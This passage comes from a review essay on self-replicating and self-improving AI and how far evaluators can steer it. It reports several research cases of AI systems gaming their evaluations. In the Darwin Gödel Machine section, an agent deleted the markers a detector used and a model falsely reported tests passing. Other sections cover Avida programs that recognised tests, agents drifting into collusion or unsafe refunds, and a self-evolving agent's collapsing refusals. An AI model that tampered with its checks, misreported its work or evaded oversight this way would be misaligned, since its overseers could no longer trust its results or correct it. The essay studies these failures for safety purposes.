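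The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the meeting, while states organised the treaty. The treaty bans biological weapons but allows peaceful and protective research, so it is a useful precedent for combining a ban with research. It is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty and still ran a huge secret weapons programme.

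The dispute over gain-of-function research is closer to the problem with self-modifying AI. This research gives an organism new abilities, and the most controversial experiments make viruses spread more easily among mammals. In October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky projects individually. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), in July 2026 the government prohibited federal support for gain-of-function research it defined as dangerous and set up risk-based oversight for other life-sciences research.

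In gain-of-function research, the experiment itself creates the hazard, because one way to learn which mutations let a virus spread is to make a virus that has them. Similarly, one way to learn how far an AI agent can improve itself is to let it try. More time for study doesn't guarantee that people will agree about the danger. The pause at Asilomar led to rules that officials could soon relax, while the pause on gain-of-function research led to case-by-case review and then, nearly nine years later, to a funding ban. A funding ban would also work poorly for AI, since withholding federal grants would hardly affect companies that pay for their own research.

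Greenbaum argues that restraint succeeds only where people have a substitute for the technology, rivals gain little by defecting, or regulators can target a chokepoint. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. That may be true of AI in general, but a ban on releasing self-replicating agents comes closer to meeting the first two. Most users would be well served by agents that a person starts, and an honest company would gain little by breaking the ban. Research on self-improvement fits the conditions much less well, because a company that gives up a faster way of building better models may fall behind one that doesn't. A ban on releasing replicators is therefore more likely to last than a ban on self-improvement research.

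### Which positions fit together

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents fits well with contained research on them. Even someone who thinks nobody can steer AI without understanding it can support both, because keeping an agent in a laboratory doesn't require predicting what its descendants would do outside. Ulrich proposes tiered "digital biosafety levels", which could serve the same purpose as the containment levels used after Asilomar. A tiny replicator on a single machine might need only a basic sandbox, while a capable agent that can write its own tools might need a separate building with no network connection.

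The risk of an escape would depend on the number of laboratories as well as the quality of their containment. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance per year of letting a replicator escape, the chance of at least one escape over ten years would be about 33% with 20 laboratories and about 6% with three. That favours licensing a few laboratories to do the riskiest work and having them share results with regulators before publishing anything.

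Aguirre's proposal to ban even building self-replicating and self-improving systems is harder to reconcile with the demand for study first, because researchers would not have the systems they would most want to study. They could still learn from digital organisms like those in Avida, and from ordinary agents whose prompts and memories people copy. Anyone who expects that evidence to be good enough can consistently support both the ban and study first.

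Complete central control conflicts with the strong claim, because if nobody can steer AI without knowing how it adapts, nobody yet knows how to design the controls that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want immediately. Under the weak claim, a government could still require approval for replication now and use research to find out which approval checks agents learn to pass.

Estep's plan can be combined with a temporary suspension like the one *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* suggests, but only if developers build a way to suspend self-improvement beforehand. They would also have to agree on who could order a suspension and on what evidence. Otherwise each company would decide for itself whether to suspend its own most valuable project.

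Research in a sandbox can't show which variants customers, criminals or competing companies would choose to copy, because none of them are in it. Lineage records, which track the version each agent was derived from, could provide some of that evidence for agents already on sale, without anyone releasing a self-replicating agent.

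## Whether AI replicators adapt, and how

Sandbox experiments can still show whether programs that copy themselves adapt. Researchers have run them since the early 1990s, first with short programs and more recently with language models. These experiments bear directly on the claim that AI systems that spread will also evolve.

### Parasites that nobody designed

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions. The program measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of that size and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit, so some copies differed from their parents. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

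One mutant had only 45 instructions and no working code for copying itself. Tierra let programs run code in a neighbour's memory, so the mutant reproduced by running its neighbour's copying code. It was little more than half as long as its host, so it also reproduced faster. Ray had not written a parasite or rewarded parasitism. Once parasites were common, hosts whose code they couldn't use left more copies, and resistance spread. Later, another kind of program appeared that took over any parasite that ran its code and made the parasite copy it.

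Avida's programs also copy themselves instruction by instruction, and the experimenter usually sets the error rate. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) regard systems like these as the natural place to test ideas about inheritance. One important difference is that an AI agent may control how accurately it copies itself, while a program in these systems can't normally switch off the errors because the system introduces them.

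### Five ways a language model could reproduce

Hintze set out to test whether language models could meet the Darwinian definition of life, which requires them to reproduce with inherited differences and evolve. He distinguishes five ways a model could reproduce. In three, the model passes on a "genome" or a body of training text, and in the other two it passes on only its weights.

| Way of reproducing | What a copy inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
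|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file | Reproduces but can't evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | The genome, a text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Mutating the weights | The weights | Changes made by a program the model writes | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
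| Teaching | The genome and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of computing | Copies the genome well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | One round of extra training | Not tested |

Other researchers had already shown that agents can copy their own weight files. Hintze tested retraining, mutating the weights and teaching.

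### Reproducing from a text

The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, which it must use both as instructions for building its offspring and as text to copy into them. Hintze's genomes work this way. His sandbox, "the box", runs the genome as a program, which trains a new model to output the genome. The box then samples text from the new model to use as the next genome. It also blocks each model from reading its parent's files, so none can copy the parent's weights.

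Each generation needed fresh training, so Hintze used tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. A model chooses each byte of text by chance, according to the probabilities it has learned, and its mistakes are the mutations. If it gets each byte right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it copies a genome of L bytes perfectly is

$$P=q^L$$

The first genome had 1,791 bytes. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were perfect copies, or roughly one error per 5,000 bytes. None of the 17 imperfect copies could reproduce, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One had a garbled file name, for example, so the box couldn't find the model it had trained.

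To find out whether offspring inherit mutations, Hintze added comments, which the model copies but the computer never runs. One mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Writing such a genome takes a capable model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote every ancestor in Hintze's study while working as his coding agent. He then gave other models a description of the task, and five of nine flagship models wrote a genome whose offspring could reproduce. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the eighteen models he ran on local machines did. When Hintze sent the same request directly to Opus 5.5, its provider's content filter blocked it.

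### What selection improved

The first genome already copied itself well, which left little for selection to improve. Hintze therefore built a poor copier, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were perfect. Its genome had 48 short lines that together set the model's size and training, so a mutation in one line could make the copier slightly better or worse without breaking it.

He ran a population of 100 of these models and gave each the same computing budget, B. Training a model used up C of its budget, and each offspring cost a further R. The number of offspring was therefore

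$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{B-C}{R}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Measured in trillions of operations, B was 40 and R was 1. The next generation was a random draw of 100 from all the offspring, with no score for quality. Two mutations took over the population:

| Model | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Perfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
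| With one mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The model with one mutation took more resources to train and had fewer offspring than the ancestor, but it produced six times as many perfect copies. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were perfect copies. If errors are independent, the error rate per byte had fallen about 35-fold.

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents based on how few resources they used to reproduce. One mutant's settings were so badly damaged that it barely trained its model, so it used very few resources and took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

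### What adapted and what drifted

Copying accurately is a narrow skill, so Hintze also tested whether a lineage could adapt to a task. He gave one genome 64 letters that determine how a player moves in a simple game of falling blocks. The player has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but a blind spot makes the two look alike unless the player remembers what it saw earlier. A random controller handles about 47% of blocks correctly, and the best one without memory handles 77.5%.

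At each step Hintze kept the best-scoring offspring that could itself reproduce. The lineage beat the best memoryless controller within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics chip. It adapted this fast because its genome contained a mutator that changed about 4 of the controller's 64 letters in each offspring and was designed to leave everything else unchanged.

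Traits that Hintze didn't select for tended to decay. Another genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and at first its model could answer questions about all of them. Hintze recorded the answers but selected only for fast, accurate copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. At a constant rate, half of the facts would have mutated after about 700 steps. By step 97, even the mutator in the game-playing lineage could no longer write three of the twelve letters that controllers use.

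When people breed AI systems for usefulness, a habit such as accepting shutdown could fade even if it didn't hurt an agent's performance, because nobody was selecting for it. Also selecting for the habit should slow its loss, provided a test can measure the habit.

### Teaching a real language model

Hintze's tiny models had learned little beyond their own genomes. To test whether a model with general knowledge could reproduce, he used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far too much to pass on in a genome, so Hintze had it train a child model. The parent generated a large body of text, and the child, which started with random weights, learned to match the parent's predictions for each next token. The child also trained on reciting the genome.

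He measured how much of the parent's ability the child recovered on seven standard tests, using

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{child's score}-\text{chance}}{\text{parent's score}-\text{chance}}$$

averaged over the tests. A child that does no better than guessing scores 0, and one as good as its parent scores 1.

After training on up to 2.4 billion tokens, the best child recovered 0.36. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79, and solved none of the hard programming tasks. But 11 of its 16 sampled offspring were perfect copies of the genome. The ability to reproduce therefore passed to the next generation much more easily than the knowledge that made the parent useful.

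Hintze expects further losses in every generation. If each child recovered 0.36 of its parent's margin over chance, a great-grandchild would have less than 5% of the original model's margin. More training would help. His best-fitting curve levels off at 0.41, but a straight line fits the data equally well.

The evidence for a continuing lineage is also thin. One child's genome trained a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and that grandchild produced no offspring that could reproduce. The child that recovered 0.36 took about two days to produce on a rented data-centre chip, or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

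### Lineages that stop mutating

A capable model that spread on its own would have good reason to copy its weight file instead, since this takes far fewer resources and loses nothing. Hintze tested whether such a lineage could still evolve if it mutated the weights as it copied them. Each tiny model wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching game. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

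No population came close to a perfect controller. The average score rose from 50% to at most 60%, and the best population reached 77%. Mutations occurred in the copying code as well as the controller, and most mutations that had any effect broke the copying. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out.

Twelve other populations at that rate stopped mutating. Two stray characters had turned the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so models with this change copied themselves perfectly from then on. The change arose independently in all twelve populations, and nearly all their surviving members had it.

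Some invented numbers show why it could take over. Suppose a fraction d of a mutating model's offspring have a fatal mutation, while a model that copies perfectly has no such losses. If they are otherwise equal, the ratio of perfect copiers to mutators after n generations is

$$R_n=\frac{R_0}{(1-d)^n}$$

When d is 5%, perfect copiers that start as 1% of the population become the majority after 90 generations. Perfect copying rules out a better controller later, but selection acts on the offspring a model leaves now.

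Living things face the same pressure. Hintze cites 2008 research by Jeff Clune and others, which found that selection lowered mutation rates even where higher rates would have been better in the long run. But chance and the resources needed for greater accuracy keep organisms' mutation rates above zero, whereas a language model can reduce its own rate to exactly zero.

Hintze tried to keep populations of self-copying models adapting by giving no offspring to any model that was identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that experiment died out, either because damaging mutations accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

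Only twelve of the 400 populations in the main experiment froze, and Hintze reports none at the lower mutation rates, where perfect copying has less of an advantage. Errors also fell, though not to zero, among the models that reproduced from a text, which is further evidence that selection removes variation even when a population begins with plenty.

### Does spreading lead to evolution?

These results weaken the claim that an AI system which spreads will evolve. Exact copying rules out evolution, and even if some copies mutate, selection may favour those that don't. A large population can keep adapting only if something keeps supplying variation.

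A runaway replicator whose copies stay identical could be easier to control, since repeated sweeps wouldn't select for evasion. But the copies could still do a lot of damage, and the authority would have to reach them all. Hintze's game also stayed the same for all 5,000 generations. If defenders kept changing their methods, a lineage that had stopped varying might lose out to one that still varied, but his experiments don't test this.

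They also don't cover agents that pass on changes to their prompts and memories while their weights stay the same.

### Agents that inherit prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether populations of 20 such agents evolve. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

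The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. The researchers also ran a control in which they removed agents and chose parents at random.

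| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The population evolved quickly, even though no weights changed. In the market with fines, an average run replaced fewer than 19 agents over 25 rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs.

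Selection for brevity in the token market had the side effect of making agents less accurate, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The average agent was still losing money in the last round, and accuracy might have fallen further in a longer experiment.

The control used random copying to separate the effect of selection from any bias in how the model rewrites prompts. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the model's rewriting does tend to raise accuracy, that bias may explain about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines, and selection in the token market would have had to overcome it to push accuracy down.

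A language model can also be a poor source of variation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had appeared before, so each of these chains produced at most about 20 new structures. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program didn't get stuck in this way. Selection might preserve the rare new structures, but a lineage that relies on a language model for its mutations could run short of new designs even if every copy differs from its parent.

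### Agent societies that don't measure selection

Several studies from 2026 describe populations of agents in evolutionary terms without measuring natural selection among them. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes closest to measuring it. Its agents search for food on a grid, reproduce and die, and their offspring inherit a slightly altered version of the parent's personality scores. The population therefore has heredity and variation, but the results don't show whether some personalities left more descendants than others.

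They do trace the descent of texts that agents leave for one another, such as food maps and rules for sharing. A separate language model judged which earlier texts had influenced each new one. In the standard setting, the longest chains of influence averaged 175 links, but chains stayed short when agents couldn't read what others had left. As far as the language model's judgements are reliable, this is evidence of cultural inheritance, but it doesn't show that the agents themselves evolved.

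In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and let them rewrite the files that describe their own identities. What the agents wrote when left to themselves became more distinct from one agent to another. None had offspring, so no changes could be inherited. The researchers had planned to let each agent run only until its money ran out, but none earned enough to survive, so they gave each one $15 a day. The study shows lasting self-modification, but the allowance removed the main pressure that could have made some agents outlast others.

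*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes selection as an assumption. Over 2,000 simulated generations, users tend to copy the model and attitude of agents that do better in group games, with occasional random changes. The simulation can show where such imitation would lead, but not whether real users choose agents this way.

### From toy systems to deployed models

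Najarro and colleagues argue that a good experimental system should make clear what it represents, and that its results should hold when incidental details change. By that standard, Hintze's experiments are strongest as evidence about mechanisms. He shows that language models can pass on mutations, that selection can improve them and that unselected traits can decay. The frozen populations depended on the design choice to have the model write the code that mutated its own weights. But that choice is relevant to real agents, because an agent that copies itself may also control the copying.

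The experiments provide much less evidence about how fast large models would evolve. Mutations to working code killed most of Hintze's imperfect copies, whereas every agent in the market experiment submitted an answer in every round, no matter how a model had rewritten its prompt. Switching from code to prompts can therefore matter more than changing the model's size. Neither study shows that a large agent could pay for its computers or evade people trying to remove it, because the researchers supplied the computing and nobody tried to remove the copies.

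These experiments also can't show whether complex drives would evolve. Boudry writes that a desire for self-preservation would have to come from direct programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Accuracy and brevity changed within 25 rounds, but a single sentence in a prompt can change either one. If a sentence were also enough to make an agent better at surviving, that change might evolve just as quickly, without the agent acquiring anything like an animal's drive to survive.

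For the models companies release, the relevant populations may be lineages of whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a lineage broadly, to include models made by fine-tuning or retraining an earlier one, or by using it to teach a new one. On this view, training a single model is like an organism's development, and selection happens when some models become the parents of later ones. The definition fits current practice well, but it doesn't show how strongly any trait affects which models leave descendants.

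Open-weight models come closest to the one way of reproducing that Hintze didn't test. People copy a model's weights, fine-tune the copy on new text and release the result for others to build on. Each copy keeps most of its parent's abilities without having to learn them again, and fine-tuning on different texts keeps adding variation. Such a population could keep evolving even if no model in it could copy itself.

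## Whether self-modifying systems go where their evaluators point them

People who fine-tune an open-weight model and pass it on often keep the versions that score best on some test. The test then shapes later versions, no matter who does the copying. This suggests that a central authority could steer these models by choosing the test, without controlling every copy. But that works only if selecting for high scores produces what the test's designers intended.

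### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores meant

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code and a program tests the results. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It would rewrite itself only after proving that the change raised its expected utility. Nobody can prove this in practice for a real agent, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead.

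A proof would have settled whether a change improved the system on the chosen measure, though not whether that measure was the right one, and a benchmark score settles neither question.

The results on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, show why the first question matters. Agents attempted at most 50 tasks each, and the best score rose from 14% to 38% over 80 rounds. On the full benchmark, the original agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%, so the gain was about a third smaller. Luck could explain the difference. An agent that solves 30.7% of all the tasks will solve at least 38% of a random 50 about one time in six, and the researchers were picking the highest of many scores.

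The rest of the gain was real, and some of it carried over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the best agent from the Polyglot run. Much less carried over in the other direction. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent and 50% for the best agent from the SWE-bench run. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of general skill, but most of what the Polyglot run rewarded seems to have been useful mainly for Polyglot.

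Keeping only agents that outscored their parents would also have been a mistake. It would have ended the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, which descended from agents that scored lower than their own parents at rounds 4 and 56. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, tries to address this by judging the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

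### The agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried the loop on a different goal. They had noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of earlier steps, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

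Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 through genuine improvements. Its lineage had tried fixes such as deleting claims of tool use when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented results, but the detector could no longer find them.

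The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents because they found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read it. This wasn't enough, since the score still relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. A log that the sandbox kept outside the files an agent can edit would have been harder to tamper with. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for future systems, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

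### Who is doing the breeding

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it remains a breeder setting because people set its benchmarks. Boudry is right that the researchers controlled which agents reproduced. But the rule for choosing parents favours high scorers, so it would have favoured the agent that cheated in this episode, and researchers who looked only at the scores could have bred from it.

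*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more influence over which variants arise. People still decide which variants survive only if they control the evaluator.

In some systems the evaluator changes too. Zong and colleagues list TriPlay-RL, which simultaneously trains an attacker, a defender and the evaluator that judges them. Another, CoVerRL, trains a verifier to check answers. When it has no correct answers to learn from, it uses the model's most frequent answer. If the model makes the same mistake more than half the time, the mistake counts as correct, and training could make it more common. In such a case people no longer set the target directly, even though nothing has escaped.

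### How fast a system can adapt

The more widely AI systems can search for improvements, the more their evaluators matter. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents working at once reached a solution in about 88 hours. They then took 17 hours to write out and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Few goals outside mathematics have an evaluator as reliable as Lean.

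Lo and Zhao model how fast different kinds of evolution proceed and what happens when the evaluator is wrong. In their model, each generation of agents meets one of two situations. Action a succeeds in the first, which occurs with probability p, and action b succeeds in the second. An agent that takes the right action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

Every agent in a lineage takes action a with the same probability, f, and all of them face the same situation at once. If they always took a, the lineage would die out the first time it needed b. The average growth of a large lineage per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

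$$\ln m+p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when f equals p. Lo and Zhao use the term growth regret for what a lineage loses by having any other f:

$$D(p\,\|\,f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If action a is right 80% of the time but the agents in a lineage take it only half the time, then p is 0.8, f is 0.5 and the regret is about 0.193. That lineage typically grows about 82% as much in each generation as one whose agents take action a 80% of the time.

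Next, p suddenly changes. A share of the population, q₀, already has the new best behaviour, while everyone else still has the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to catch up.

In Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the better-adapted lineage gradually takes over by leaving more copies. In Lamarckian evolution, the lagging lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of the gap between its f and the new p in each generation, and its copies inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the lagging lineage also produces n variants per generation before it learns. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ, and an outside evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target.

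In all three cases, regret eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\kappa t}$, where t is the number of generations and κ is the adaptation rate:

| Kind of evolution | What changes | Adaptation rate κ |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Each lineage's share of the population | $2\Delta$ |
| Lamarckian | Shares, and behaviour through learning | $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$ |
| Agent-directed | Shares, and behaviour through learning and search | $-2\ln(1-\lambda)+2G_n(\rho)$ |

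Here Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new conditions, and $G_n(\rho)$ is the average amount by which the best variant reduces the logarithm of the gap. If a single variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), $G_n$ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Extra variants always help, but each adds less than the one before.

Agent-directed evolution can be much faster than the other two kinds. In Lo and Zhao's example, p moves from 0.40 to 0.60, one agent in 10,000 is already adapted, learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant can close up to half. Cutting regret to 1% of its starting value takes about 145 generations of Darwinian evolution, 22 of Lamarckian evolution, and about six of agent-directed evolution with a single variant per generation. Most of the Darwinian generations pass before the rare adapted lineage becomes common.

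That ranking depends on how well agents learn. Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian the slowest if

$$\lambda>1-e^{-\Delta}$$

The results for expected times also require that some agents start out adapted and that the target for reducing regret is strict enough. In the example with p at 0.8 and f at 0.5, learning has to close more than 17.5% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 10%, the long-run Lamarckian rate is 0.21, below the Darwinian rate of 0.39. A little learning can slow a population down because it makes the lagging lineage good enough to survive before it has fully caught up.

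### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao then replace the evaluator's correct target with a wrong one, keeping the true p the same. In the example, if the target is 0.6, the lagging lineage moves from 0.5 to about 0.6 and stays there. Its true regret remains near 0.092, even though it has become almost perfect by the evaluator's measure.

With more search, the system reaches the wrong target sooner. If learning closes a fifth of the gap to the target in each generation, f comes within 0.002 of 0.6 after 18 generations. If the best variant also closes half the remaining gap each time, f gets that close after five generations.

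How much harm that does depends on where the wrong target lies:

| Evaluator's target | What happens to true regret, starting from 0.193 | Final true regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Rises throughout | 0.335 |
| 0.6 | Falls, then stops falling | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | Falls towards zero as f nears 0.8, then rises | 0.044 |

A poor evaluator can still be useful, since a target of 0.6 roughly halves the regret. With a target of 0.9, people would do best to stop the process early. People could not tell this from the evaluator's score, which keeps improving to the end in all three cases.

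Making search more expensive doesn't fix the problem either. Lo and Zhao calculate how many variants an agent should produce to adapt using the fewest resources. If learning closes 10% of the gap, a variant can close up to half, and each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the agent should produce five. A tax on computing power would lower that number and give people more time to notice the error, but the lineage would still be heading for 0.6.

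In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake. Lineages with f at 0.8 keep growing faster than those stuck at 0.6, and the population recovers. If one agent in 10,000 has the better behaviour, its lineage needs about 100 generations to become the majority. If the evaluator's target were 0.79, it would need about 30,000 generations because the advantage would be small.

I would not count on this correction. It requires agents that nobody has led astray, and people must choose which agents to copy by their real results. The Darwin Gödel Machine copies agents according to their scores, so it has no such correction. Lo and Zhao also treat the behaviour that spreads best as the behaviour people intended, but the two can be very different. If scam agents make more money than honest ones and owners copy the agents that earn the most, natural selection will move the population away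 from honesty, and a good evaluator would have to counteract it.

The result that the system ends up in the wrong place also follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because every variant in the model moves some distance towards the evaluator's target, even if that target is wrong. Real variants can make things worse, or score well in ways nobody had thought of.

### Programs that slowed down for the test

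Ofria's attempt to stop fast-copying programs in Avida illustrates the second problem. Mutants evolved that paused during his test and copied quickly afterwards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how the mutants did this and what finally stopped them.

Programs in Avida that perform certain tasks run faster, and so copy themselves faster. To study how programs cope with high mutation rates, Ofria tried to hold their copying speed constant. But he tested every mutant on the same inputs, so programs could evolve to recognise the test environment.

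He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main population. This helped, but programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy faster later.

Repeated tests would probably have caught more of these programs. Suppose Ofria had run ten independent tests and rejected any program that performed the task in even one. A program that performed it one time in eleven would still pass about 39% of the time, though it would gain much less speed.

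His third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each lineage and immediately deleted any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Because this check ran all the time, there was no separate test for a program to recognise.

Ofria's result is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer these systems by studying them. He kept the same goal, worked out why each rule failed and eventually found one that held. But to enforce it, he relied on being able to follow every line of descent and delete any program at once, and nobody has those powers over open-weight models on private computers. His goal was also modest, since he only wanted to stop one measurable trait from increasing.

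Programs can defeat a test in cruder ways. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the test or forbidding the trick. The 32 anecdotes in their paper are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so we can't use them to estimate how often evaluators fail.

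### Did anyone direct evolution to a chosen outcome?

A June 2026 study appears to have done what Ofria found so difficult. In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin used an evolutionary search to tune the settings of artificial-life simulations, selecting for a measure of complexity they had designed. The measure starts with how differently the parts of a simulation behave at each moment, then captures how much that pattern changes when viewed over shorter and longer periods. A simulation whose parts always differ by the same amount scores zero.

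The tuned settings scored higher than matched random ones in three kinds of simulation, so the researchers got what they selected for, a higher score on their own scale. They didn't select for a particular behaviour, such as cooperation, and the simulations contained no AI agents.

The dynamics of the tuned simulations also differed more between small and large areas, although the search had not selected for this. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues welcomed this property, which they connect to a physical theory of life. Someone breeding AI agents for a high score could also get traits they hadn't selected for and might not want.

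### Agents that drift as they learn

A record of which actions earned good feedback may be enough to move an agent away from what its developers wanted, even if the agent has no descendants. Han, Xiong and colleagues tested this with maths problems in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025). Agents could reason directly, which subtracted 0.2 units from their reward, or use a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 but was more accurate. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one.

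The researchers had trained one small model to use the tool and get answers right. It then worked through simple problems while a history of its choices and rewards accumulated in its prompt. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without this training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the training had become a disadvantage.

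The agent had learned a habit that was right for simple problems. Using the tool carries an extra penalty of 0.5 units, so on a simple problem it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, 10 points is enough. The feedback taught the agent the right habit for the problems it was practising on, but the agent also applied that habit to problems where it was wrong.

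Han and colleagues also put eight agents in a game where each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When it required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero.

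The designers of an environment can therefore influence which way agents drift. Training can also reduce drift. In a third experiment, agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their roles over six rounds, while agents trained to stay in their roles mostly did so.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar drift in agents that change their memory, tools, workflow or weights. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a large open-weight model spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saving the strategies it learned, with no change to its weights. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests on the RedCode-Gen safety benchmark fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

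Drift can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave one customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. Models that trained themselves on their own data became less safe more gradually, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

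In another of their experiments, a system became less safe without any change to the underlying model. An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for coding tasks, and the best version made three attempts at each task and picked one. The workflow's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step tended to favour more detailed answers, including more harmful ones.

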